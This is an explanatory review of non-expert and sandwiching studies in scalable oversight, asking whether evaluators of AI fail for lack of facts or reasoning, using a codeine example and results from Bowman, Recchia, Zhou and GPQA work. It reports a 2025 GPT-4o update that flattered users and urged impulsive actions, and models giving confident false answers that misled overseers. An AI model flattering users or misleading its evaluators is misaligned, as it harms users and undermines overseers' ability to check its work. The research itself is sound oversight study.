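# Non-expert and sandwiching studies: do evaluators of AI fail for lack of facts or lack of reasoning?

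## What a non-expert evaluator may be missing

An evaluator of AI is a person or model that decides whether an AI system's answer is right or good. Non-expert studies test human evaluators outside their own field. For example, researchers give pharmacology questions to capable people with no training in the subject and compare their answers with those of experts. The participants may work alone, with web search, or with a language model such as ChatGPT. Sandwiching studies are non-expert studies in which the model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts. Non-experts often judge wrongly. They may lack facts, or they may have the facts but be unable to reason from them to the answer, and researchers can't tell which from a score alone.

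### Why the cause of an error matters

Developers use evaluators' verdicts both to train models and to check them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT by rating its responses with a set of reward signals, some of which come from people, and making highly rated responses more likely. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The company thinks that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable responses, probably amplified the shift. Users' verdicts had also failed to reveal the problem before the full release, when those who tried the model seemed to like it.

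AI raters can do part of this work, but they still rely on people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI rater that searches the web and decides whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini is accurate. On 1,918 sentences, it agreed with the reference verdict 87.7% of the time, while 475 people recruited online averaged 75.1%. However, the reference verdicts came from higher-quality human raters, and the people recruited online beat the AI rater, 71.3% to 60.5%, on the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

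Experts cannot simply replace these raters, because expertise is narrow. A cardiologist, for example, is a non-expert in most of medicine. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) points out that common training methods assume humans can supervise reliably. But a hard question that crosses several fields may have no single expert who can answer it. The paper proposes asking each specialist only to judge whether a particular option is wrong.

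Evaluators will keep making errors, and the right remedy depends on the cause. Evaluators who lack facts need a reference work, a search engine or an expert to ask. More sources won't help someone who has already read the relevant facts but cannot reason from them. That person needs decomposition (splitting the question into steps small enough to check), a critique that points to the weak step, or more time.

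Jain and colleagues compared several kinds of help on the 280 difficult sentences. Raters who did their own research without the assistant were right 69.3% of the time, and those who also saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time. Versions that added the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence did not significantly improve on unassisted work. The AI's verdict was wrong on about four in ten of these sentences, so its reasoning often pointed to the wrong answer. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict together did better than unassisted raters where the AI was right, and worse where it was wrong. Quoted evidence is therefore the safer help to take from an unreliable assistant, but the study does not establish that raters needed facts rather than reasoning, because it does not show how well they would have done with sound reasoning.

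Elsewhere, writers have tended to assume the cause of evaluators' failures. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) holds that non-specialists cannot reliably judge health advice or an analysis of a geopolitical crisis because they lack "structured domain knowledge", but it attributes AI judges' disagreements with experts to missing expert reasoning. A lack of knowledge or a lack of reasoning could explain either failure. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines its non-experts as people missing "some crucial skills or knowledge", which leaves open which of the two they lack.

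### One question and several ways to get it wrong

Does codeine relieve pain better or worse in a patient who takes a drug that blocks the enzyme CYP2D6?

Codeine relieves pain less well when another drug blocks the enzyme CYP2D6. Codeine has little painkilling effect of its own. The body uses CYP2D6 to convert part of it to morphine, as the US drug regulator, the FDA (2023), explains in a letter on codeine for children. Morphine is the most potent painkiller among codeine's products. People who inherit a poorly working form of the enzyme risk getting too little relief, and a blocking drug can put other patients in much the same position. According to *Update of the Scientific Opinion on opium alkaloids in poppy seeds*, a European review, people who take a blocker such as quinidine (a heart-rhythm drug) form only negligible amounts of codeine's products, and the codeine loses its effect.

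Suppose an AI system answers "better", and three evaluators all approve the answer.

One evaluator has never learned that an enzyme must convert codeine into the active painkiller. This evaluator thinks that codeine is itself the painkiller and that the enzyme clears it away, so blocking the enzyme should leave more painkiller in the body. The evaluator reasons correctly from a false premise. This is a knowledge gap, meaning that the evaluator fails because a needed fact, definition or method is missing, and would succeed if given it. Someone who lacks the fact but would still go wrong after learning it does not have a knowledge gap in this sense.

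Another evaluator learned in a pharmacology course that the enzyme CYP2D6 converts codeine to morphine, but never thinks of it. This could easily happen if the question is put as it would be in a clinic, about a patient on paroxetine who has just received codeine. Paroxetine is an antidepressant that blocks CYP2D6, but nothing in the question mentions enzymes. The evaluator checks the AI's answer for dose, drowsiness and addiction, and passes it. In a relevance failure like this one, the evaluator knows the fact, or could find it, but does not see that it bears on the question. Web search helps little here, since a person who does not suspect an interaction has no reason to search for one.

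The remaining evaluator knows that CYP2D6 turns codeine into morphine and that the patient's other drug blocks CYP2D6, but still concludes that pain relief improves. The evaluator reasons that blocking the enzyme keeps codeine in the blood for longer, and that more codeine means more relief. Part of this is true. The US label text in NDCList's *CYP2D6 Inhibitors* confirms that blockers can raise the level of codeine while lowering that of morphine. But the evaluator tracked codeine instead of morphine, which provides most of the relief. This is a reasoning gap, because the evaluator already had the facts needed to reach the right conclusion.

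All three look the same when the answer is scored. A correct answer can be just as uninformative, because someone can memorise a rule without understanding it. Someone who has learned only that CYP2D6 blockers weaken opioids gets codeine right but may then go wrong on oxycodone, an opioid that is active without conversion. Nahid, McDonough and colleagues (2025), in *CYP2D6 Phenotypes and Emergency Department Visits Among Patients Receiving Opioid Treatment*, followed 31,669 patients on four opioids. Among those taking codeine, hydrocodone or tramadol, reduced enzyme activity (from genes, blockers or both) was associated with 1.34 times the odds of a pain-related emergency visit. For oxycodone the figure was 1.03, statistically indistinguishable from no difference. Asking about both codeine and oxycodone therefore helps an experimenter find reasoning gaps.

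Psychologists have produced relevance failure in the laboratory. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, had people read a story about a military problem and its solution, then gave them a medical problem with an analogous solution. Readers tended to find that solution if they got a hint to use the story. They already had the information they needed, and the hint added only that it applied. Later researchers call this the inert knowledge problem. According to *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation*, learners who fail on a new problem can typically solve it once asked to think about how it relates to the earlier examples.

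An evaluator may also lack tacit skill, meaning know-how that is hard to write down. Before OpenAI's April 2025 release, some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had no fact to pass to a colleague and no argument that a colleague could check. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

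Practice may build skill of this kind. When Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of raters again, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and quoted evidence no longer gave a significant benefit on the difficult sentences. The raters may have become better at searching and weighing sources. Weaker raters may also have dropped out.

### The supply test

Knowledge gaps and reasoning gaps are both defined by what an evaluator does with the facts in hand, so the obvious experiment is a supply test. Researchers give an evaluator the missing facts, keep everything else the same, and check which errors disappear. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on language models in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They treat an improvement as a sign of missing knowledge and persistent errors as a sign of limited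 reasoning.

For the codeine question, the experimenter might give evaluators a sheet stating three facts: codeine relieves pain mainly after the body converts it to morphine, the enzyme CYP2D6 does the converting, and paroxetine blocks CYP2D6. An evaluator who had thought codeine itself relieved the pain would now reject the answer "better". An evaluator who already knew these facts but tracked the wrong substance would approve the answer again.

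The experimenter can misread the results if the sheet includes the conclusion as well as the facts. The label text at NDCList gives the two drug levels and adds that the fall in morphine could reduce pain relief, which is the answer. If the sheet included that sentence, evaluators with a reasoning gap could copy the conclusion, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute their errors to missing facts. Using free web search as a supply test has the same defect, because evaluators can find conclusions as easily as premises.

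Relevance failures are harder to distinguish from missing facts. A sheet with only three facts on it also hints that those facts matter, so it helps an evaluator who knew about the conversion but didn't think of it. Li and colleagues raise the same ambiguity for models, since a supplied fact may be new to the model or may be one it already had but failed to retrieve. To separate the two in people, a study could borrow Gick and Holyoak's method and give some evaluators a hint with no facts in it, such as "consider what the body does with codeine". If the hint alone corrects an evaluator's judgment, that evaluator already knew the fact.

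The opposite test, which supplies reasoning and withholds facts, is harder to design. An experimenter could ask the evaluator to write down each step between swallowing the tablet and feeling less pain, and to say what the other drug does at each step. This breaks the problem into parts without supplying any pharmacology. It is much harder to critique the AI's answer without supplying facts, since the natural way to criticise "better" is to say that codeine has to become morphine first.

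### Why there is no single share of blame

Even a clean test that supplies evaluators with facts, reasoning help, or both does not give a single number for how many errors are due to missing facts. Suppose that, of 100 errors, facts alone would fix 45, reasoning help alone would fix 20, and the other 35 would need both. An evaluator who makes one of those 35 errors does not know that the body converts codeine to morphine, and would still track the wrong substance after learning it. Missing facts account for 45 errors if those 35 are left out and 80 if they are counted.

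| Help | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Facts only | 55 |
| Reasoning help only | 80 |
| Both | 0 |

When some errors can be fixed only with both facts and reasoning help, the credit each gets depends on which the evaluators receive first. Suppose evaluators make 100 errors. If an experimenter supplies facts first, errors fall to 55 and reasoning help then removes the rest, so facts get credit for 45. If another experimenter starts with reasoning help, using the same evaluators and questions, errors fall to 80 and facts then remove the rest, so facts get credit for 80. Both measurements are correct, but they differ by 35 because that many errors need both kinds of help, and whichever kind comes last gets credit for them.

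Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they divide a disease among its causes. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell, 2020) defines a cause's sequential share as the fall in cases when it is removed after certain other causes, divided by the original number of cases. The shares always add up to the same total, but each one depends on the order of removal. A standard solution is to average over every possible order, which here gives facts (45 + 80)/2 = 62.5 and reasoning (20 + 55)/2 = 37.5. By convention, this average splits the 35 joint errors equally between facts and reasoning, though neither kind of help cures any of them by itself.

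Shares also don't have to add up to 100%. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer: 12 cases per 100,000 person-years among people who both smoke and drink, 3 among those who only drink, and 4 among those who only smoke. Without smoking, the rate of 12 would fall to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of the cases. Without drinking, it would fall to 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. The sum exceeds 100% because some cases need both causes, so removing either one prevents them. The evaluators' 35 joint errors have the opposite effect on the sum. Either lack is enough to produce these errors, so removing only one prevents none of them, and the shares for each kind of help on its own add up to 45 + 20 = 65.

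For a practical decision, the order usually depends on what help the raters already have. A laboratory that gives its raters no help and can afford only one kind should compare the 45 and the 20, the gains from each kind alone. One that already gives them good critiques should look at the 80, the gain from adding facts.

Real experiments leave a further uncertainty because different mixtures of errors can produce the same totals. Evaluators who have read a fact sheet can't be retested as if they hadn't, so experimenters usually compare separate groups and see only totals like those in the table. Suppose that either kind of help alone would cure 10 of the errors, 35 need facts specifically, 10 need reasoning help specifically, and 45 need both. The four totals would be the same as before. Help can also cause errors, as the AI's reasoning and verdict did for Jain and colleagues' raters, and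 a group total shows only the net change. An experiment that runs only the facts condition reveals even less, because it cannot separate the 20 errors in the earlier mixture that reasoning help alone would have cured from the 35 that needed both.

### Guessing and the question sets

Most of the experiments use multiple-choice questions, and guessing distorts the count. The usual correction is

(p − c)/(1 − c)

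where p is the observed accuracy and c is the accuracy of blind guessing. Chance-corrected accuracy is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect score. With four options c is 0.25, so an evaluator who gets 55% right scores (0.55 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.40.

The formula assumes that an evaluator either knows the answer or guesses at random. On that assumption, this evaluator knows the answers to 40 of the 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60, getting 15 of those right for a total of 55. Counting only the 45 errors therefore understates the number of questions the evaluator couldn't answer. Real evaluators fit the assumption only roughly. Someone who can rule out two options guesses correctly 50% of the time, and the correction then treats partial knowledge as full knowledge of fewer questions. Someone with a reasoning gap may not guess at all. The evaluator who tracks the wrong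 substance picks "better" every time, and a run of questions with equally tempting wrong answers would push the corrected score below zero.

Four sets of questions recur in this research, and they differ in what the non-expert lacks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and many require specialised knowledge. QuALITY contains multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Bowman and colleagues made it hard by allowing five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so their participants lacked time rather than facts. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions with four options each, written to be too hard for skilled non-experts even when they can search the web. Researchers often use a selected subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500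 questions written by specialists in more than a hundred subjects. Most of the questions require a short written answer, so blind guessing scores close to zero.

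## Sandwiching: a model placed between non-experts and experts

If a model knows more than everyone who checks it, nobody can tell whether the checkers did well. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching as practice for that situation. Non-experts would try to get good work out of the model, and experts would provide the standard for judging the result.

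### Cotra's proposal

Cotra's main example was GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. It had been trained on so much text about illness that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. The problem was to get the best advice it could give, and to know that this was its best. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human but doesn't pose this problem, because wins and losses provide all the feedback it needs in training. Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, where no such signal exists and people have to judge the output.

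In each of Cotra's three example projects, researchers first train a model on demonstrations and feedback from experts, which sets the standard. They then try to reach the same standard using only non-experts. The non-experts for a coding model can't code "and/or couldn't solve the puzzles themselves". Those for a model that answers questions in economics or physics know very little about the field. Those for a model that translates between English and French are fluent in one language and have at most a dictionary for the other.

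These people lack different things. Someone who can't code doesn't know a programming language or its methods, while a programmer who can't solve the puzzle knows both. The translator with a dictionary can look up any word but may not know the grammar. Cotra's "and/or" groups participants who lack knowledge with those who lack reasoning ability.

The proposed remedies are just as mixed. Models could explain technical terms or find and summarise papers, which would help people who lack facts. Researchers could split a problem among many people, which would help those who can't manage the whole chain of reasoning. Models could also explain their own behaviour in simpler terms, and researchers could train the participants and separate their good judgments from their mistakes. Cotra expected a successful project to combine several of these. That makes sense if the aim is to oversee a model, but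 researchers might not learn from such a project whether the participants had lacked facts or reasoning.

In the discussion under Cotra's post, one commenter argued that the experts and their data must be absent from training. Cotra agreed, and regretted not stressing it. Without this rule the task could be trivial, since one could get expert medical advice from GPT-3 by training it on expert medical advice. That shortcut won't exist for a model that outperforms every expert. Cotra hoped that tools which help people at several levels of ability, without relying on anyone more capable, would keep working when models became slightly better than the best humans.

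Another commenter was more pessimistic and compared the non-expert to a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve and the lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. The commenter wrote that people have had this problem for centuries, and that an owner who also knew the law would still usually get a better contract.

Another suggestion in the same discussion is to make non-experts of people who can do the task, by giving them too little time or withholding some relevant facts. This is the most useful suggestion for separating the causes of failure, because the researchers would know what they had taken away.

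### The protocol of 2022

In November 2022, Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published the first experiment based on Cotra's idea. Their protocol has three roles. The experts have all the skills or knowledge that the task requires. The model has most or all of them but doesn't reliably use them. The non-experts lack some crucial "skills or knowledge" but must still get the model to perform reliably. The quoted phrase leaves open whether non-experts fail for lack of facts or lack of reasoning.

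The work proceeds in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get the model to do the task well until they are convinced that it does. The experts examine the result only after the non-experts stop, comparing it with what the model does under the experts' own careful supervision. In the outer loop, researchers revise the method of oversight and have the non-experts try again. The goal is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because no one will be able to run the outer loop once models surpass the experts.

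During the inner loop, the non-experts may not use any help from experts, including existing writing. For example, a group trying to get medical advice from a model couldn't consult the medical literature. In a supply test, evaluators receive reliable facts, but in a strict sandwich their only source of facts is the model they are supposed to check. A participant who lacks a fact has to ask this unreliable source for it and then decide whether to believe the answer.

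Bowman and colleagues relaxed the protocol in two ways in their experiment. They kept the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but not retrain it. They argue that this loses little, because a team that reliably gets good answers through conversation has shown that people can draw out the model's abilities, and researchers could later train the model on those answers. They also replaced the experts with existing answer keys. This made scoring easy, but an answer key shows only whether a response is wrong, while an expert who reviewed the participant's work could also say whether the participant had lacked a fact or reasoned badly.

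### The experiment

The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful. Participants answered either exam questions from MMLU or questions about long stories from QuALITY, which had a five-minute limit. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. They earned at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers.

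Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. When working alone, they could not use the web or any other resource. With the model, they could ask it anything and reset the conversation. They also rated their confidence in each answer.

Participants saw the correct answer after each question. This departs from the protocol, because real overseers would have no such feedback, but Bowman and colleagues wanted participants to find out which strategies worked. The feedback seems to have taught them little else, since their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

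The results exclude one participant from each group. Working alone, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, far above the other participants and above the model, so neither was a non-expert in the sense that sandwiching requires. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them also makes it harder to see cases where the model fails to help.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
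|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, answers pooled | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best setting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, answers pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In its best setting, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version a separate scoring model rated highest. For MMLU, its prompt also included five example questions with answers. People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did in this setting on both tasks. They also beat their own unassisted scores, by 18 points on one task and 28 on the other.

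Assistance from the model closed about 55% of the gap between unassisted people and experts on MMLU, and about 63% on QuALITY. These shares are the gain from assistance divided by the gap: (75.4 − 57.2)/(90.0 − 57.2) for MMLU and (76.8 − 48.6)/(93.5 − 48.6) for QuALITY. Correcting the scores for guessing doesn't change the shares, because it multiplies the gain and the gap by the same factor.

The MMLU figure depends on a rough estimate of expert accuracy. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) put this at 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real test-takers where exam results were available and an educated guess where they weren't. The model closed 65% of the gap if experts would really score 85%, and 48% if they would score 95%. In the same paper, unspecialised workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks,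 scored 34.5%. Bowman and colleagues' participants scored well above that without help, even with the strongest of them left out, so they were hardly typical non-experts.

Each condition had 100 questions, so each score could also be several points off. The gain from assistance is too large to be explained by this error, but smaller differences are only suggestive. Sandwiching also no longer works with exam questions like these, because later models have overtaken the experts.

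### What each task takes away

The two tasks gave similar scores, but their participants were short of different things.

QuALITY participants lacked time rather than knowledge, and the "experts" in the table are people without the five-minute limit. Comparing the two groups is therefore close to a supply test in which the text is what's supplied. Four people with five minutes got 50% of the questions wrong between them, while the untimed team got 6.5% wrong, so about 87% of the errors disappear when people have time to read. The comparison is imperfect because the untimed readers were different people and also had longer to think. But participants who used the model got 76.8% right within the same five minutes, so much of the loss must have come from not finding the relevant passage.

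The participants' notes support this. Participants used the model mainly as a search tool, asking it for a quotation that contained the answer and then checking the quotation against the story. Even when the model paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term that they could search for. It was less useful on questions of interpretation, such as the message of a story, where participants thought it was more likely to invent things.

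On MMLU, participants mostly lacked knowledge, since they couldn't look anything up. Bowman and colleagues left two outliers out of the results, one from each task. They could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the pair they concluded that the MMLU outlier was unusually good at trivia and the QuALITY outlier unusually good at speed-reading. These skills match what each task requires, which is knowing the facts for MMLU and getting through the text for QuALITY.

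Pooling the participants' answers supports the same conclusion. Without the model, the pooled answers of four people scored 8.8 points higher than the average individual on MMLU but only 1.4 points higher on QuALITY. This is what one would expect if people know different facts that help on MMLU, but are mostly guessing on QuALITY because each has skimmed only a fraction of the story. With the model, pooling added only 2.6 points on MMLU but 9.2 on QuALITY. MMLU participants were now getting facts from the same model and could pick up the same errors from it. QuALITY participants also shared a model, but each could check its claims against the story.

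Bowman and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average distance between how confident people were and how often they were right. On QuALITY, where participants could check the model's claims against a text, access to the model cut the error from 17 points to 7. On MMLU, where they had nothing to check against, the error doubled from 6 points to 12, as average confidence rose from 54% to 80% and overtook accuracy.

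Most of the gap between these participants and experts is better described as a lack of facts than as a lack of reasoning. But some MMLU questions also require calculation or several steps of inference, and nobody sorted the participants' errors by type.

### Who supplied the facts and who did the checking

Bowman and colleagues expected the model to contribute specialised knowledge that participants lacked but to be poor at putting that knowledge together, leaving that part to the participants. This fits the MMLU participants' notes, which show that they learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its long chains of reasoning, especially its arithmetic.

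Participants built their strategies around this. Many asked for definitions and specific facts before showing the model the whole question, and one wrote that this helped them avoid "getting primed into believing false answers". They put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between, so that it couldn't adjust later answers to match earlier ones. They also asked it to show its steps and corrected mistakes they spotted, but the model accepted wrong corrections as well as right ones.

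On this reading, the model gave participants knowledge they lacked, and they made up for gaps in its reasoning. If so, the experiment would be good evidence that capable people need facts more than help with reasoning.

The transcripts are less clear-cut. In one that Bowman and colleagues picked at random, the question describes a deed that limits how a buyer may subdivide some farmland and asks what kind of legal provision this is. The participant asked the model to define a negative covenant (a promise not to do something), an affirmative covenant and a covenant for quiet enjoyment, then asked which of these a restriction on lot size would be. The model correctly answered that it was a negative covenant, and it gave the same answer after a reset, when the participant pasted in the whole question. The model therefore supplied both the facts, by defining the terms, and the legal reasoning,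 by applying them. The participant contributed by breaking the question into parts and checking that the answers agreed, but that isn't legal reasoning.

Participants also accepted false claims when the model made them sound confident and plausible. In one example from Bowman and colleagues, a participant had to say which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant followed the recommended procedure of asking separate true-or-false questions, with a reset before each. The model wrongly denied that authoritarian leadership produced the most, and the participant chose democratic leadership.

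Here the participant lacked a fact. Anyone who knew the result of the experiment could have answered at once, and someone who didn't couldn't have worked it out by thinking carefully. But the model also contradicted itself in the transcript. In one conversation it ranked laissez-faire leadership as the least productive style, with authoritarian leadership in the middle, and in the next it called authoritarian leadership the least effective. Checking for consistency wouldn't have given the participant the answer, but it would have given them good reason to doubt the model.

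This kind of checking fell short even when the group was most confident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the pooled answer had the maximum possible confidence of 99%, but only 81% of these answers were right. The roughly 16 wrong answers among them made up about three-quarters of the group's 22 errors. An overseer who sent only the doubtful answers to an expert would have missed most of the mistakes.

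The pooling method is partly responsible. It multiplies the participants' stated probabilities together, which treats them as independent. If three people each choose the same option with 80% confidence, the pooled confidence exceeds 99%. If all three heard the same false claim from the same model, the method counts one piece of evidence three times. The 81% therefore shows that agreement between non-experts is weak evidence when they share a source of facts, not that individual participants were certain and wrong this often.

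### Knowing when to defer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that some of the team's advantage on MMLU came from a much simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This requires no ability to detect the model's errors. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data and found that participants were significantly less likely to be right on MMLU when they had exchanged more than one turn with the model. The same pattern appeared in a replication.

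The correlation with longer conversations doesn't prove this, because people talk for longer about questions they find hard. But a rough calculation shows how much the simple strategy could achieve. Correcting the unassisted score of 57.2% for guessing suggests that participants knew about 43% of the answers. Suppose they gave those answers themselves and copied the model's direct answer to the other 57%. If the model was right on 57.2% of those, as it was overall, the team would score 43 + (0.57 × 57.2), or about 75.6%, close to the actual score of 75.4%.

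The calculation favors the simple strategy because it assumes that people know exactly which questions they can answer, and that the model does as well on the questions they can't answer as on the others. In practice people and models tend to find the same questions hard, so participants probably added something by cross-examining the model. Still, they didn't need to be good at checking to get the headline result on MMLU. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72.0%, about five points below the actual 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues likewise note that deferring doesn't explain the QuALITY result, where people could bring different skills to the task.

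If the team's advantage came largely from participants' own knowledge, it should disappear when they lack that knowledge. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people recruited online. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose questions that would be hard without specialised training. Participants scored 55% alone, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. They then questioned a version of GPT-3.5 whose direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Their instructions described the strategies from the 2022 experiment.

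With the model's help, the participants scored 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have got by copying its direct answers. Without their own knowledge to draw on, they no longer outperformed the model.

Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and they reached the right answer on 72 of these 192 questions. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together information from different prompts, or both. So people with almost none of the relevant knowledge could sometimes reason their way past a wrong answer. But the overall score implies that they also failed to reach the right answer in roughly 100 cases where the model's direct answer had been correct, which is more than the 72 they corrected.

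Participants also took tests of general reasoning. Accuracy on the main task correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25), more weakly with skill at syllogisms (0.15), and not detectably with the other two tests. Neither numeracy nor syllogistic skill predicted the outcomes once the researchers controlled for the other features of the experiment. If weak general reasoning had been the main obstacle, better reasoners should have done noticeably better. However, four questions per person is a noisy measure, and these tests don't measure the ability to reason within law or medicine, which may only come with knowledge of the field.

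Together the two experiments weaken the idea that people supplied the reasoning in 2022. Participants contributed their own facts, but on the questions where they needed the model least. Where they had no facts, they could spot contradictions but couldn't reliably tell a true claim from a false one. Missing knowledge is still the more likely cause of failure on MMLU, but for a different reason from the one the participants' notes suggest. People seem to need some knowledge of a subject to check the model's claims about it.

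### A model in the non-expert's place

A sandwiching study with people usually takes weeks to set up, and each question can take a participant tens of minutes. In artificial sandwiching, a weaker language model takes the non-expert's place, so researchers can test a new protocol in a few hours. A small model might query a larger one about exam questions, or a model that can only take in a short text might query one that has read a whole document. The second setup is a machine version of timed QuALITY. Recchia and colleagues describe a large study of this type, in which Kenton and colleagues (2024) replaced human judges with weak models, including in debates where two models argue for opposing answers.

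The method is attractive for separating knowledge from reasoning because a language model, unlike a person who has read a fact sheet, can start afresh. Researchers can give it the same question with and without the facts and see which errors disappear.

Choosing the weaker model is harder. A small model usually has less knowledge than a large one and is also worse at reasoning, so pairing them doesn't separate the two causes of failure, which is the same problem as in the phrase "skills or knowledge". The short-text version is better in this respect because the researchers know what they have withheld. A small model's gaps in knowledge may also differ from a person's. If it was trained on much the same text as the large model, it may rate the same false claims as plausible.

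The experiment also needs something for the weaker model to guard against. If the stronger model is trying to help, the weaker model does best by asking for the answer and accepting it, so the experiment doesn't test oversight. Researchers may have to make the stronger model misleading on purpose, as debate does by assigning one side the wrong answer.

### Non-experts who know what they want

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies sandwiching to software, in a setup similar to the business owner and the lawyer from the discussion of Cotra's post. The non-experts want a website but can't specify one professionally. They may not know which technical choices their goal involves, or may lack the time and patience to spell them out. Before anyone writes code, the model has to write a product requirements document, which describes what the site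 must do.

Their system divides the document into a tree of small decisions. At each branch, the user chooses or ranks a few options, or replies "don't care" or "don't know". The system then summarises the preferences so far and revises the rest of the tree. When every branch is complete, a strong model writes the document.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 37 cases built from real websites. For each case, a language model wrote a target document representing what the user wanted, and the new document was scored by the share of the target's requirements it met. With GPT-5 as the writer, the tree of questions scored 0.670, free-form conversation scored 0.503, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, working from the initial request alone, scored 0.481. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tree scored 0.554, 54% higher than free-form conversation, which is the paper's headline result. But conversation did unusually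 badly with that model, and the tree's gain over Google's own coding tool was 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tree only narrowly beat Anthropic's coding tool, by 0.618 to 0.597.

This is mostly an artificial sandwich. The language model DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert, and another model applied the scoring rubric in place of an expert. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulated user with human annotators on 272 decisions. Its decisions matched theirs 67.7% of the time, not far below the 72.2% agreement between the annotators. However, they could not get GPT-5 or Claude to play the part, because neither would give the "don't know" or "don't care" answers that a non-expert would. This is a serious limitation of simulated users in a study of missing knowledge, where admitting ignorance is the behaviour that matters most.

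One real non-expert also used the system, on 10 cases, and the documents came closer to the target as the interaction went on. In a sample from these sessions, the task was a tool for monitoring how quickly a website loads around the world. The system asked how sensitive its alerts should be, how to define "slow", and which regions to cover. The user accepted the recommended option for the first two and made their own choice only about regions, the one question that needed no expertise. People may have deferred in much the same way with MMLU. The part of the finished document that the researchers scored met several of the target's requirements but omitted the command-line tool and programming interface it also required.

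It is hard to say whether the tree of questions supplies facts or reasoning. It helps with reasoning by splitting a large problem into small ones. But users also learn from the lists which options exist, and the attached explanations contain facts that a non-expert may not know. The tree can also fix relevance failures by raising an issue that the user would not have thought to mention. Zhou and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts removed. On the section about core functions, closed questions alone raised the score by 4.7%, and a version that also carried preferences through the tree raised it by 11.7%. Keeping track of earlier decisions therefore seems to matter, but the test does not separate the effect of splitting up the problem from the effect of the information in the closed questions.

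The "don't know" button could help separate a lack of facts from a lack of reasoning. Users press it when they don't understand a choice, so a researcher could respond with a short factual explanation and see whether the user can then decide. Zhou and colleagues instead trained a smaller model to ask questions that drew fewer "don't care" replies. With GPT-5 writing the documents, this raised the average score from 0.616 to 0.629. Adding rewards based on the target document raised it to 0.659, but that brings the expert's standard into training, which is the help that Cotra's rule was meant to exclude.

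## Questions that a web search does not answer

The participants in the 2022 sandwiching experiment could not look anything up when they worked alone, so nobody knows how well they would have done with reference material. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues gave a different group of non-experts access to the web, and they still got most of the questions in GPQA (graduate-level Google-proof Q&A) wrong. Since these non-experts could look up facts and still failed, their problem may not have been a lack of facts.

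### Building a Google-proof test

Rein had the oversight of AI in mind. In an interview in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Rein recalls wondering how people could trust a model's work on tasks that need expertise they don't have. To study that, researchers need questions with known answers that non-experts can't simply look up.

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research organisation Epoch AI, explains in its *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that these specialists tried to answer one another's questions, and that the chemistry questions proved really hard for physicists. The non-experts were therefore scientists too, and it would be hard to recruit more capable non-experts. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes them as having PhDs in other scientific fields.

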